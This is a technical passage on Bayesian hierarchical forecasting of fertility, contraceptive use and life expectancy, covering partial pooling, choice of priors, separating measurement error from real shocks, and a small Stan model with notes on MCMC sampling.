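The fitted curves for Thailand and India stay close to each country's own long record. Mozambique's fertility was still 5.1 children per woman in 2005–2010. The 95% interval for its fastest five-year fall includes India's pace but not Thailand's, so its slow start narrowed the range of plausible rates but left it wide.

This uncertainty carries over into the forecast. For 2045–2050, the 80% interval for Mozambique's fertility was 1.85 to 3.42, which is 1.57 children wide, compared with 0.94 for India. The median for Mozambique was 2.6, while the UN's forecast at the time was 2.4 and the US Census Bureau's was 3.2.

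The amount of pooling also differs between parameters within a country. Mozambique's history contains some information about how its decline began, but almost none about $\Delta_4$, the level at which the decline will have nearly stopped. Its estimate of $\Delta_4$ is therefore nearly the same as the world distribution. Similarly, *Bayesian Statistical Modeling in Action for Estimation and Forecasting* (Alkema, Susmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that a country's data from the start of its transition cannot show the ceiling that its contraceptive use will eventually reach.

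### Exchangeability

Partial pooling from a single world distribution assumes that countries are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the country names wouldn't change the joint probabilities the forecaster assigns to the parameters before seeing the fertility data. The assumption requires only that the forecaster has no other information about which countries will be fast and which slow, so countries can still differ as much as the data suggest.

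Demographers usually know a country's region, its level of schooling and the date when its decline began. If any of these predicts the pace of decline, countries are exchangeable only after the model has taken it into account. The model can let the mean of the world distribution depend on the predictor, as in a regression, which requires reliable data on the predictor for every country. It can also group countries and pool within the groups first, which requires only a list of the countries in each group.

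Exchangeable parameters don't make countries' futures move together. Two countries can have nearly the same curve and still receive unrelated shocks in every simulated year, unless the model also correlates the shocks, as a later section explains.

### Two levels or four

bayesTFR has two levels of pooling, country and world. Alkema and colleagues considered adding groups of neighbouring countries but decided against it because neighbours can follow very different paths. Mozambique's decline had started slowly and that of Zimbabwe, next door, had been fast. With a regional level, Zimbabwe and other neighbours would have had more influence on Mozambique's forecast.

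Models of contraceptive use usually have four levels:

$$\theta_c \sim N(\theta_{\text{subregion}}, \tau_1^2), \quad \theta_{\text{subregion}} \sim N(\theta_{\text{region}}, \tau_2^2), \quad \theta_{\text{region}} \sim N(\theta_{\text{world}}, \tau_3^2)$$

The choice matters most for countries with little data. If the earlier country, with an estimate of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.4, is in a subregion with a mean of 0.9 and a spread of only 0.1, its pooled estimate is 0.91 instead of 0.68. If the subregion's mean were 0.3, the pooled estimate would be 0.34. In both cases the country's own data have a weight of 6%.

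Modellers don't have to pool every parameter in the same way, as the next table shows.

| Model | Pooled parameters | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility, bayesTFR | All five curve parameters | Country, world |
| Fertility, B-spline | Curve weights | Country, world |
| Contraceptive use, logistic | Pace | Country, subregion, region, world |
| Contraceptive use, logistic | Timing, developing countries | Country, subregion, region, world |
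| Contraceptive use, logistic | Timing, developed countries | Country, world |
| Contraceptive use, logistic | Ceiling | Country, world |
| Contraceptive use, B-spline | Curve weights, level in 1990 | Country, subregion, region, world |
| Contraceptive use, B-spline | Ceiling | Country, world |
| Child mortality, UN inter-agency group | Size of the shocks | Country, world |

For the logistic model, Susmann and colleagues explain that the modellers expected the pace to differ between regions, the timing to vary among developing countries, and the ceiling to vary less. In the child mortality model, each country's level and long-term slope have vague priors and are not pooled, so the model estimates them almost entirely from the country's own data.

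The number of levels in the hierarchy is partly a matter of convention. In the same paper, Susmann and Alkema use B-spline models that pool fertility curves across the world and contraceptive-use curves by region, in each case because the established model did so. Pooling contraceptive-use curves by region is also practical, because a country with only one survey has no observed change in use, and data from neighbouring countries are often the best available evidence of its trend.

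The fitted subregional curves suggest that the groups capture some real differences between regions. The curve for eastern Asia differs clearly from the one for Asia as a whole, partly because contraceptive use rose steeply in China and South Korea between 1970 and 2000. Eastern Africa's curve has two peaks, as Kenya's does.

A drawback is that modellers have to choose the groups. *Global estimation of unintended pregnancy and abortion* (2020) compares its modellers' older groupings with those of the Global Burden of Disease study and mostly adopts the study's "super-regions" as its top-level groups. But it keeps the modellers' own "Viet-China" region, and so combines South Asia, Southeast Asia and Oceania into one group where the study had two. The current contraceptive-use model follows the groupings of the same research programme. For unmarried women it changes them to reflect cultural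 norms about sex outside marriage, so a country can be grouped with different countries depending on which women's contraceptive use the model is estimating.

Some groups are also too small. In the contraceptive-use data, Northern America consists of only the United States and Canada, so Susmann and Alkema merged it with Europe. Even with well-chosen groups, the model must estimate the spread between regions from a few regional means. For the ceiling and the curve weights, the 2025 contraceptive-use model constrains the spread to shrink at each step down from the world to the country.

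The contrast between Mozambique and Zimbabwe is weak evidence against a regional level for fertility. If neighbours usually differ as much as those two, the model will estimate a large spread within regions, and the regional means will have little influence. If the two are an exception, a regional level would improve most other forecasts in Africa. Fitting both versions and comparing their forecasts on held-out data would help test this, particularly for countries early in their decline.

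### Countries that don't fit the pattern

A normal world distribution pulls every country's estimate toward the mean by the same fraction of its distance from it, so the most unusual countries move the furthest. With the numbers used earlier and a standard error of 0.4, an estimate of 1.0 falls by 0.32 and an estimate of 1.4 falls by 0.64, to 0.76. The larger adjustment is sensible if the high estimate is mostly error, but if the country really is that different, the model has replaced good information with a pattern the country doesn't follow. A world distribution with heavier tails would pull extreme countries less, but it would also leave more error in estimates that are extreme by accident.

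Israel illustrates the problem. It is a rich country, but its fertility was 2.81 children per woman in 2005–2010, after a slower decline than in most countries. Alkema and colleagues forecast a median of 2.06 for 2045–2050, with an 80% interval of 1.58 to 2.57. They considered this compatible with studies that had concluded that further decline would be slow or might not happen. But the interval implies a probability of less than 10% that fertility stays where it was. Partial pooling is only part of the reason, because the curve itself allows only decline at this level.

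The poor fit for Zambia is more likely due to the formula for the curve than to pooling. The five-year falls in Zambian fertility had recently become larger, and the typical double logistic curve fitted by bayesTFR did not capture this. Susmann and Alkema's B-spline followed the falls more closely, although it also pools all countries in one world distribution. When a country's data depart from its fitted curve, the forecaster can refit the curve with much weaker pooling. If the gap remains, the shape of the curve is probably the cause.

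An unusual country can also distort the forecasts for other countries. Suppose 20 countries have accurately measured values with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the forecaster adds one with a value of 2.0. The mean rises to 0.67 and the standard deviation to 0.36. The pooled estimate for the country with an estimate of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.4 rises from 0.68 to 0.82, partly because the mean is higher but mostly because the larger spread weakens the pooling for every country. With 200 ordinary countries instead of 20, it would rise only to 0.70, so a single outlier has much less effect in a world model than in a regional group.

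Very small countries are also a problem because their birth rates fluctuate more by chance and the world distribution treats each country as one draw, whatever its population. Without an exclusion rule, a few dozen small islands could affect the estimated spread more than India, China and the United States together.

### A pattern learnt from earlier declines

The world distribution at any date comes from the declines that have happened so far, and later declines may follow a different distribution. Exchangeability excludes this possibility by treating a decline that began in 1960 and one that began in 1995 as draws from the same distribution.

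Alkema and colleagues fitted their model to data up to 1980 and compared its fertility forecasts with later UN estimates. For 1995–2000, 21% of the estimates were below the model's 80% intervals and 7% were above, when each figure should have been about 10%. Fertility had generally fallen further than earlier declines implied, probably in part because birth rates collapsed in eastern Europe in the 1990s.

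The errors for African countries in the 2003 test were in the opposite direction. The median bayesTFR forecast there was 0.31 children too low, and the more flexible B-spline's was 0.21 too low. Both models pooled African countries with the rest of the world, so one would expect low forecasts if faster declines in Asia and Latin America had shaped the world pattern. But pooling can't be the whole explanation, because 26% of outcomes in Asia also fell above bayesTFR's 80% intervals and none fell below them.

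A regional level helps with only part of this problem. Data from several African countries can improve each country's estimate of how its decline starts. But few countries in sub-Saharan Africa had neared the end of their declines, so a subregional mean for $\Delta_4$ would depend on the regional mean, which would depend on the world mean. For that part of the curve, a model with more levels would still borrow mostly from the same distant countries. A forecaster could instead let the mean depend on the date when the decline began, or refit the model without the earliest declines to see how much the African forecasts change.

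### Fitting a country against a fixed world distribution

Forecasters usually fit small and unusual countries after the others. They first run the model without these countries and save the draws of the world parameters. A second MCMC run then updates only the excluded country's parameters, using the saved world distribution as the prior. The excluded country still borrows information from the others but doesn't influence their estimates.

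The bayesTFR function `run.tfr.mcmc.extra` fits selected countries or regions without rerunning the world simulation. It originally handled very small countries, countries with unusual histories, and aggregates such as whole regions. Liu and colleagues extended it to countries already in the main run, so an analyst can change Nigeria's survey data and refit Nigeria without waiting several hours for a new world simulation. The new results overwrite the old ones, so the developers advise working on a copy. The world distribution still contains a small contribution from Nigeria's old data, which hardly matters among some 200 countries.

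This procedure keeps the unusual country from affecting the other countries' estimates, but its own estimate is still pulled towards the world pattern. If Israel were fitted afterwards, its estimate would still be a weighted average of its own data and the world mean. Excluding Israel would also make the estimated spread between countries slightly smaller, which would make the pull a little stronger. When a country's history clearly conflicts with the world pattern, the forecaster has to widen the prior for that country or model it separately.

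Contraceptive-use modellers use the same technique, but for speed. *Fpemlocal* (Guranich, Cahill and colleagues, 2021) describes a package that fits one country in less than a minute on an eight-core computer. The global model was too slow for the workshops where officials prepare their own estimates. The package holds fixed everything that isn't specific to the country, including the subregional pace, the between-country variances and the error variances of each data source. For Indian states, it treats India as the subregion and each state as a country within it.

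The package fixes these quantities at single best estimates, whereas bayesTFR reuses the whole distribution of draws. With a spread of 0.2, a mean estimated from 200 countries has a standard error of at least 0.014, and ignoring it barely affects a country's interval. For a subregion with four countries, the standard error is at least 0.1, and ignoring it makes the prior for a country without data about 11% too narrow.

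Ševčíková, Raftery and Gerland (2017), in *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates*, tested a version of this one-way pooling on 1,092 regions in 47 countries. They used each country's posterior as the prior for its regions, but the regions did not affect the country. A simpler method, which multiplied each simulated national path by a regional factor that drifts slowly towards 1, gave better forecasts. With pooling, regions diverged from the national path more than they had in the past, and when their shocks were independent they overtook one another far too often. For regions that share a government, a language and a labour market, a forecast of the national path can be more useful than a shared set of curve parameters.

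## Choosing priors and separating noise from real change

The pooling formulas in the last section treated the standard error of each country's estimate as known. In a fitted model, it depends on how much of the movement in a series is measurement error and how much is real change. The forecaster therefore needs values for s, the standard deviation of the measurement error, and σ, the standard deviation of the yearly shock. A single short series rarely contains enough information to estimate both, so the result depends heavily on the priors.

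### One series, two unknowns

Suppose one source publishes a figure every year, and its error in year $t$ is $e_t$. The change from one figure to the next is

$$y_{t+1}-y_t = g + \varepsilon_t + e_{t+1} - e_t$$

The source's constant bias cancels out. The shock and the two errors are independent, so their variances add:

$$V = \mathrm{Var}(y_{t+1}-y_t) = \sigma^2 + 2s^2$$

The following change, $y_{t+2}-y_{t+1}$, contains the error $e_{t+1}$ again, but with a minus sign. If the drift is steady, the two changes have nothing else in common, so their covariance is

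$$C = -s^2$$

If one survey comes out too high, the series shows a false rise followed by a false fall, whereas a real shock produces a lasting rise. Solving the two equations gives $s^2=-C$ and $\sigma^2=V+2C$.

If the real yearly shocks have a standard deviation σ of 0.06 and the measurement error has a standard deviation s of 0.10, the variance of the observed yearly changes is $0.0036+0.0200=0.0236$. The covariance between neighbouring changes is −0.0100, so their correlation is −0.42. The correlation would be 0 without measurement error and −0.5 without real shocks.

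Suppose the forecaster's sample gives the right variance but a covariance of −0.008. The estimate of σ is $\sqrt{0.0236-0.0160}=0.087$. If the covariance is instead −0.012, the estimate of σ² is −0.0004, which is impossible, so the best estimate of σ is zero. The two samples have correlations of −0.34 and −0.51. With 15 observations, the sample correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so sampling error alone often produces larger differences.

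The split between measurement error and real shocks matters because only the shocks accumulate. Over 25 years, independent yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.06 children add up to a standard deviation of 0.30. With a yearly standard deviation of 0.087 the total is 0.44, and with zero the shocks add no uncertainty to the forecast.

The carry-over term in the yearly fertility model makes it even harder to separate survey error from real change. Carried-over shocks push consecutive changes in the same direction, which hides the reversals that errors produce. With the carry-over of 0.7 and shock of 0.056 from Liu and colleagues' example run, consecutive real changes have a covariance of +0.0043. A survey error with an s of 0.066 would cancel this, and consecutive observed changes would look uncorrelated, as in an ordinary random walk measured without error. The difference would appear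 only in changes two or more years apart.

### Failures in simulated data

Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015) tested how often this goes wrong in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*. Ecologists use the same kind of model to track animals, whose true position or population changes over time and is measured with noise. The researchers simulated 1,400 series of 100 observations each, with measurement error fixed at 0.1 and real shocks ranging from 0.01 to 1. The true value kept 70% of its level from one step to the next.

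The researchers then estimated the true values twice, once with the correct parameters and once with parameters estimated from the series. In 29.6% of the simulations, the second set of estimates had an error more than 50% larger than the first. These failures were most common when measurement error was much larger than the real shocks, which is when a forecaster most needs an error layer. In many failed fits, the estimate of the measurement error s was close to zero, so the model followed every noisy observation as if it were true. When the researchers fixed the measurement error at its correct value, the failure rate fell to 5.0%.

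A random walk, which the fertility model uses, did better. But some estimates still fell to zero when the error was ten times the shock, and national series are much shorter than 100 observations. Lengthening the simulated series to 500 observations did not fully solve the problem.

Bayesian fitting made the failures harder to notice. The researchers refitted the model by MCMC with very vague half-normal priors, using a scale of 100 for quantities of about 0.1. No estimate fell to zero, the posteriors had a single peak, and all but 37 of the 1,400 fits passed the convergence check. Yet the estimates were often far from the true values. A more useful check is to plot the posterior draws of s against those of σ. If one rises whenever the other falls, the data determine their combined size but not how it divides between them.

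### What helps to separate them

The next table shows how much the estimate of σ² improves with extra information in the example above, where the true value is 0.0036. Each series has 15 yearly figures and a known drift. The standard errors come from a large-sample formula, which is rough for such short series.

| Information available | Approximate standard error of σ² |
|---|---|
| One source, s unknown | 0.0043 |
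| One source, s known exactly | 0.0038 |
| Two sources every year, s unknown | 0.0032 |
| 100 countries with one source each, all sharing σ and s | 0.0004 |

With one source, the standard error of the σ² estimate is larger than σ², and any σ from 0 to about 0.09 is within one standard error of the truth. Knowing s exactly improves the estimate of σ only a little in such a short series, although it prevents the estimate of s from falling to zero. A published sampling variance provides part of this knowledge by setting a minimum for s.

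A second source helps because two figures for the same year have the same true value, so the difference between them contains no real change and has variance $2s^2$. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite evidence that repeating a count within a survey can separate the two variances better than running the survey for longer.

Pooling has by far the largest effect. With 100 countries, it narrows the estimate of σ to within about 0.004 of 0.06. bayesTFR pools completely here, giving the same shock size to all countries at the same fertility level in the same period. But a country whose fertility is more volatile than others at its level then gets intervals that are too narrow.

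Liu and Raftery avoid estimating s and σ jointly by fixing each source's s in advance. This avoids biasing the estimate of σ only if the fixed values are right, because setting s too large makes the estimate of σ too small.

An informative prior on s is a compromise between fixing it and leaving it free. For contraceptive use, Susmann and Alkema add the known sampling variance to an extra variance for each type of source. The extra standard deviation has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which gives it a median of 6.7 percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding 19.6, so the prior makes only very large errors unlikely.

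### Priors for spreads

The same difficulty arises for the spread between countries, τ, when there are few countries or regions. The usual priors for a standard deviation differ mainly in how much probability they give to very small and very large values. The table shows each prior with a scale of 1.

| Prior | 5% chance of being below | Median | 5% chance of being above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 0.06 | 0.67 | 1.96 |
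| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.07 | 0.74 | 2.78 |
| Half-Cauchy (half-t, 1 degree of freedom) | 0.08 | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on the variance | 0.58 | 1.20 | 4.42 |

The half-normal is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. The half-t has a longer tail, which gets longer as the degrees of freedom fall. The inverse-gamma became popular because it makes the MCMC updates easy to program, but it gives almost no probability to small spreads. For example, if the spread across countries in their fastest five-year fall in fertility is 0.2 children, the inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior gives a probability of about one in 70 billion to a spread that small or smaller.

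Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, used data from eight experiments on coaching for a school test to show how the choice of prior affects estimates of the spread between schools. With a uniform prior, the data supported any spread from 0 to about 20 points. With an inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior, the posterior nearly matched the prior, which is concentrated between 0.5 and 5 points. The vaguer inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior also distorts the posterior, because it is even more sharply peaked near zero and the data can never rule out a spread of zero.

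Gelman recommended a uniform prior on the standard deviation between groups if there are at least five groups. With only three of the eight schools in his example, the uniform prior left a long tail of impossibly large spreads, and a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points removed most of it. In *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (2012), Polson and Scott argued for the half-Cauchy as the general default. But its tail is so long that MCMC can sample absurd values and run slowly. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, favoured a half-normal with a scale of 1.

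*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (Brehm, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 priors on simulated data from three models. In most settings, the half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the spread. The inverse-gamma priors had similar coverage with shorter intervals, and they caused fewer convergence problems when the true spread was very small. The evidence therefore favours half-t priors, but inverse-gamma priors can still be useful.

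The number of groups matters more than the family of the prior. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) uses half-normal priors because its design has at least 100 sites, enough for the data to determine the spread without a long tail in the prior. A world model with 200 countries also has enough groups at the country level, but not at the regional level, where there are perhaps five or six.

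Both UN models still use inverse-gamma priors for the spread between countries. In Raftery and colleagues' life expectancy model, each of these priors carries about as much information as four extra countries. That is about 2.5% of the total when the data cover 158 countries, and the researchers found that changing the priors made little difference. At a level with only four regions, the same prior would supply about half of the information.

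The choice of prior can also matter for parameters that describe a stage few countries have reached. For the long-run gain in life expectancy, $z$, the prior puts 95% of its probability on a spread between countries of more than 0.36 years. Because $z$ can lie only between 0 and 1.15, this prior favours large differences between countries in the very long run.

*Variance or Standard Deviation?* (2026) points out that the scale of a prior is a separate choice from its shape and should come from knowledge of the subject. A scale of 1 makes sense only if the parameters are roughly that size. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) gives a convenient way to judge the scale. If the standard deviation between groups has a half-normal prior with scale $A$, the absolute difference between two randomly chosen groups has a median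 of $0.52A$ and a 5% chance of exceeding $3.09A$.

For the fastest five-year fall in fertility, a prior scale of 1 implies that one pair of countries in 20 would differ by more than three children per woman, although even China's fertility never fell by much more than two in five years. A scale of 0.3 gives a median difference of 0.16 and a 5% chance of a difference above 0.93. Thailand and India differ by 0.6, which is well within that range.

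### Bounds on the curve

Outside knowledge about the parameters of the drift curve usually takes the form of a limit. The best-documented example is the cap of 1.15 years on $z$. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel plotted the world's highest recorded male life expectancy in each year since the mid-nineteenth century. The record rose almost in a straight line, by 1.11 years every five years. Raftery and colleagues reasoned that no country would outpace the record indefinitely, so they set the cap at the upper end of a 99.9% confidence interval for the slope.

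The cap limits the expected long-run gain to 20.7 years over 18 five-year steps. For Japanese men, the model forecasts a median life expectancy of 95.2 in 2095–2100, with an 80% interval of 90.3 to 99.2. Continuing the record's trend from Japan's starting level of 79 gives 99.0, just inside the interval.

The confidence interval can be falsely reassuring because it measures how well a straight line fits the past, not how long the trend will continue. Jacques Vallin and France Meslé extended the record back to 1750, found that a line with several bends fitted better, and thought the original trend might be too optimistic for the distant future. The lower limit of zero is also an assumption, since it rules out a long-run decline in life expectancy.

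Susmann and Alkema's model of contraceptive use restricts the ceiling to between 50% and 95%, and the weights of the B-spline curve to between 0.01 and 0.30. The upper limit on the weights only speeds up the computation. The lower limit rules out a weight of zero, which would stop growth below the ceiling and leave the data unable to identify the ceiling. The 50% minimum for the ceiling directly affects forecasts. If contraceptive use in a country will level off at 40%, the curve will still forecast growth, and only negative shocks can offset it.

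In bayesTFR, the fertility parameter $\Delta_4$, the level at which the decline has nearly stopped, must lie between 1 and 2.5. After fitting, the forecaster should check whether posterior draws cluster near a bound. If they do, the bound is affecting the answer and needs its own justification.

### The floor under the yearly shock in bayesTFR

When bayesTFR switched from five-year to yearly steps, the estimated shock was too small. The problem showed up in Nigeria's forecast, where the yearly model without carry-over predicted a faster decline in fertility than the five-year model had. Adding the carry-over slowed the decline, but the forecast then started from a 2020 level well below the UN's estimate.

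The cause appeared to be the shock's estimated standard deviation, which was below 0.02 children per woman. In rich countries with low, stable fertility and good birth registers, yearly changes in the TFR have a standard deviation about twice as large. Nigerian fertility, in the middle of a long decline, is unlikely to be steadier than fertility in those countries.

Liu and colleagues think that smoothing in the data probably caused the low estimate. The yearly model starts from a straight line between the UN's five-year averages. The change is the same every year along the line, so the series contains almost no sign of yearly shocks.

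A small shock also affects the estimates of the past. If σ is nearly zero, the true path has to stay close to the smooth path that the drift curve implies, and the model attributes any departure in the surveys to measurement error. This probably explains why Nigeria's estimated fertility in 2020 was lower than its data suggested.

The team solved this by setting a minimum of 0.04 in the prior for $\sigma_0$, the size of the shock at the fertility level where shocks are largest, and made this prior the default. Nigeria's intervals became wider, and its median forecast rose closer to the five-year forecast. The estimates of past fertility also moved closer to the surveys and the UN series.

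In the example run with the default settings, $\sigma_0$ has a 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.085, so it isn't concentrated at the floor. This suggests that the data fit two explanations, one with almost no real shocks and one with moderate shocks, and that the floor ruled out the first, though the run was too short to be sure. Auger-Méthé and colleagues describe the same pattern in a model of animal populations, where the likelihood often has one peak with no real shocks and another with no measurement error. They mention discarding solutions with a variance near zero as one remedy, which the floor does in advance.

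The comparison with well-measured countries is a good reason to set a floor, but it doesn't establish that the floor should be 0.04. Agreement with the five-year model is weaker evidence, because that model has its own errors. Liu and colleagues say that telling which of the first two Nigerian forecasts was better requires testing them on held-out data, and the same applies to the floor. The floor has a large enough effect to justify this test. With a carry-over of 0.7, shocks of 0.02 add up to a standard deviation of about 0.3 children over 25 years, and shocks of 0.04 to about 0.6, before the drift curve amplifies or dampens them.

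### Simulating from the priors before fitting

A prior that looks harmless on its own can imply absurd histories when combined with the priors on other parameters. Brehm and colleagues cite an argument by Gelman and others that a prior makes sense only in terms of the data it would generate. To check the priors, the forecaster draws world parameters from them, draws a country's parameters from the resulting world distribution, simulates 70 years of true values and adds survey errors. After a few hundred repetitions, the simulated series should cover everything that could plausibly happen and rarely include anything impossible.

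bayesTFR's own priors would fail this check. The prior for $\sigma_0$ is uniform from 0.04 to 0.6, and the prior for the carry-over is uniform from 0 to 1. A draw from the middle of both has a shock of 0.32 and a carry-over of 0.5. Over 25 years, such shocks add up to a standard deviation of about three children per woman, so many simulated countries would end up with negative fertility or with ten children per woman. The data from 200 countries overrule this prior. With data from only a few countries they might not, and a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 would be more sensible, because it gives the shock a median of 0.067 and only a 5% chance of exceeding 0.2.

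Simulation also shows that a very wide prior on a transformed scale can strongly favor extreme values on the original scale. One example is the prior for bayesTFR's upper limit $d$ on the five-year fall. At the prior median of the spread on the transformed scale, 0.72, most countries have a $d$ between 0.4 and 1.3, which is reasonable. But the prior puts 5% probability on a spread above 2.65. At 2.65, about a fifth of countries have a $d$ below 0.3 and another 15% have one above 2, so many cluster near the limits of 0.25 and 2.5.

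The same simulated data can show whether the model separates s from σ. The forecaster generates series with known values of both, with the same gaps and sources as the real data, and fits the model to them. If the model can't recover the known values, its estimates from the real data aren't reliable.

### Testing sensitivity afterwards

*Here's an idea for not getting tripped up with default priors* (2019), another post by Gelman, suggests comparing each parameter's posterior standard deviation with its prior standard deviation, a quick check that needs no refitting. If the two are nearly equal, the data added almost no information about the parameter. In the bayesTFR example run, $\sigma_0$ has a posterior standard deviation of 0.011, against 0.162 for its prior. For the carry-over, the figures are 0.041 and 0.289. The data greatly narrowed both distributions, but this check doesn't detect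 the effect of a hard limit such as the floor.

For parameters that fail this check, the forecaster should halve and double the scale of the prior and refit. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which researchers predict the result of a new medical study from a single earlier one. With a half-normal scale of 0.5 for the spread between studies, the 95% range for the new effect was ±1.72 on a logarithmic scale. Halving the prior's scale narrowed the range to ±1.13, and doubling the prior's scale widened it to ±3.18. One study contains no information about the spread between studies, so the estimate of that spread comes entirely from the prior.

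The comparison should cover the forecasts as well as the parameters, country by country. Changing the floor from 0.04 to 0.02 or 0.06 could move Nigeria's forecast while barely changing the world average. The forecaster should first check countries with few surveys and those at the start of their decline. If a reasonable change to a prior moves a country's median forecast by a large fraction of the width of its interval, the forecaster should publish the alternative forecast next to the main one, because the published interval doesn't include the uncertainty about the prior.

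## Fitting the model and checking the fit

The program below is a small version of the model, written in Stan, a language for describing models and sampling from their posteriors. It covers falling fertility in five-year periods. Like Liu and Raftery's model, it takes the bias δ and standard deviation s of each figure from regressions run beforehand.

### A small model in Stan

```stan
functions {
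  real drift(real x, real d, real lo, real hi) {
    return -d * (inv_logit(2.93 * (x - lo)) - inv_logit(4.39 * (x - hi)));
  }
}
data {
  int<lower=1> C;            // countries
  int<lower=2> P;            // five-year periods
  int<lower=1> N;            // observed values
  array[N] int<lower=1, upper=C> country;
  array[N] int<lower=1, upper=P> period;
  vector[N] y;
  vector[N] delta;
  vector<lower=0>[N] s;
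}
parameters {
  vector[3] m;               // centre of the world distribution
  vector<lower=0>[3] tau;    // spread between countries
  matrix[3, C] z;            // standardised country deviations
  vector[C] start;           // true value in period 1
  real<lower=0> sigma;       // size of the shocks
  matrix[C, P - 1] u;        // standardised shocks
}
transformed parameters {
  matrix[3, C] theta = rep_matrix(m, C) + diag_pre_multiply(tau, z);
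  matrix[C, P] x;            // true values
  x[, 1] = start;
  for (c in 1:C)
    for (p in 2:P)
      x[c, p] = x[c, p - 1]
        + drift(x[c, p - 1], exp(theta[1, c]), theta[2, c], theta[3, c])
        + sigma * u[c, p - 1];
}
model {
  m ~ normal([-0.5, 2.25, 5.5]', 0.5);
  tau ~ normal(0, 0.5);
  to_vector(z) ~ std_normal();
  start ~ normal(5, 2);
  sigma ~ normal(0, 0.2);
  to_vector(u) ~ std_normal();
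  for (n in 1:N)
    y[n] ~ normal(x[country[n], period[n]] + delta[n], s[n]);
}
```

The `functions` block holds the double logistic drift curve. `inv_logit` is the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-u})$, and `lo` and `hi` are the midpoints of the two S-curves. The constants 2.93 and 4.39 are $2\ln 9$ divided by the widths 1.5 and 1 from the invented country used earlier. With `d` = 1, `lo` = 2.25 and `hi` = 5.5, the function returns −0.90 at a TFR of 5, matching that country's table.

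The first three lines of the `data` block give the numbers of countries, periods and observed values. For each observed value, `country` and `period` identify the true value it measures, `y` is the observed value itself, and `delta` and `s` are its bias and standard deviation.

The `parameters` block lists the unknowns. `m` and `tau` are the centre and spread of the world distribution for three curve parameters (the logarithm of `d` and the two midpoints). Each column of `z` gives one country's distance from the centre in units of `tau`. `start` is each country's true fertility in the first period, `sigma` is the size of the shocks, and `u` holds the shocks in units of `sigma`. The `<lower=0>` bounds keep `tau` and `sigma` positive.

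The first line of `transformed parameters` calculates every country's curve parameters as $\theta_c = m + \tau z_c$, which is the partial pooling. The next two lines create the table of true values and fill in its first column. The loops then build the random walk by adding drift and a shock to the previous period's value. `exp` turns the logarithm of `d` back into a positive number.

In the `model` block, the lines for `m`, `tau`, `start` and `sigma` set the priors, which the analyst should choose and test as in the last section. The prior on `m` centres the typical `d` on $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.6 children per five years. Because `sigma` and `tau` cannot be negative, their normal priors become half-normal. Both `z` and `u` have standard normal distributions. The last two lines are the measurement-error layer.

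With 200 countries and 13 periods, the program has 3,207 unknowns, close to the roughly 3,600 in Liu and Raftery's model. It omits the recovery phase, gives all countries the same curve widths and uses one shock size at every fertility level, so it suits only countries that have not finished their fertility decline.

### One unknown at a time, or all together

bayesTFR updates its unknowns one at a time with three kinds of step. Where the distribution of an unknown, given all the others, has a standard form, a Gibbs step draws directly from it. A Metropolis–Hastings step proposes a new value and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well it fits compared with the old one. A slice-sampling step picks a random height under the density curve, then draws a value from the range where the curve is above that height. Liu and Raftery ran three chains of 12,000 rounds, discarded the first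 2,000 of each and kept every tenth round after that, which leaves 1,000 draws per chain.

This approach is slow for a random walk because each year's neighbours tightly constrain its value. If shocks are independent and there is no survey in a given year, its true value has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt2$ once its two neighbours are fixed. With a yearly shock standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.056$, that is 0.04. In Liu and colleagues' example, the posterior standard deviation of Nigerian fertility in 2019 was 0.48, so the sampler moves in steps about a twelfth of that size. Carry-over between yearly shocks constrains each year even more. The yearly model also has more than 14,200 past fertility values to update, which Liu and colleagues report takes up most of the computing time. They warn that three chains of 5,000 rounds may not converge, suggest 62,000 rounds, and expect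 a full run to take several days.

Stan uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves all unknowns together. The method treats their current values as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior density is high. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small steps using the slope of the surface, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. Stan's version, the No-U-Turn sampler, keeps doubling the length of the path until the path starts to turn back. During warm-up, Stan adjusts the step size to bring the average acceptance rate to a target, 0.8 by default.

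The advantage of Hamiltonian sampling over Metropolis grows with the number of unknowns. *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a result for $D$ independent unknowns of the same scale. A Metropolis sampler that moves them all at once must shrink its steps in proportion to $D^{-1/2}$, but a Hamiltonian sampler only in proportion to $D^{-1/4}$. With 3,600 unknowns, the steps shrink by a factor of 60 for Metropolis and about 8 for Hamiltonian sampling.

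Hamiltonian sampling needs a smooth posterior density. The logistic curve for contraceptive use has a kink at the ceiling, where growth stops, so Susmann and Alkema replaced the curve with a smooth spline approximation. In bayesTFR, setting the drift to zero below a TFR of 1 creates a similar break, and the program above leaves out that rule.

For their fertility model, Susmann and Alkema used 500 warm-up iterations and 500 sampling iterations. They raised the acceptance target to 0.999, which forces very small steps, and let each path double up to 12 times, to about 4,000 steps. bayesTFR needs far more iterations, but each one takes much less computation. The models also differ in size, because the B-spline fertility model treats the UN's estimates as exact and so doesn't estimate past values.

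### Why small spreads stall the sampler

Every country's parameter must lie close to the world mean when τ, the spread between countries, is small, but can lie far from it when τ is large. The joint posterior of a country's parameter and log τ is therefore shaped like a funnel that narrows as τ shrinks.

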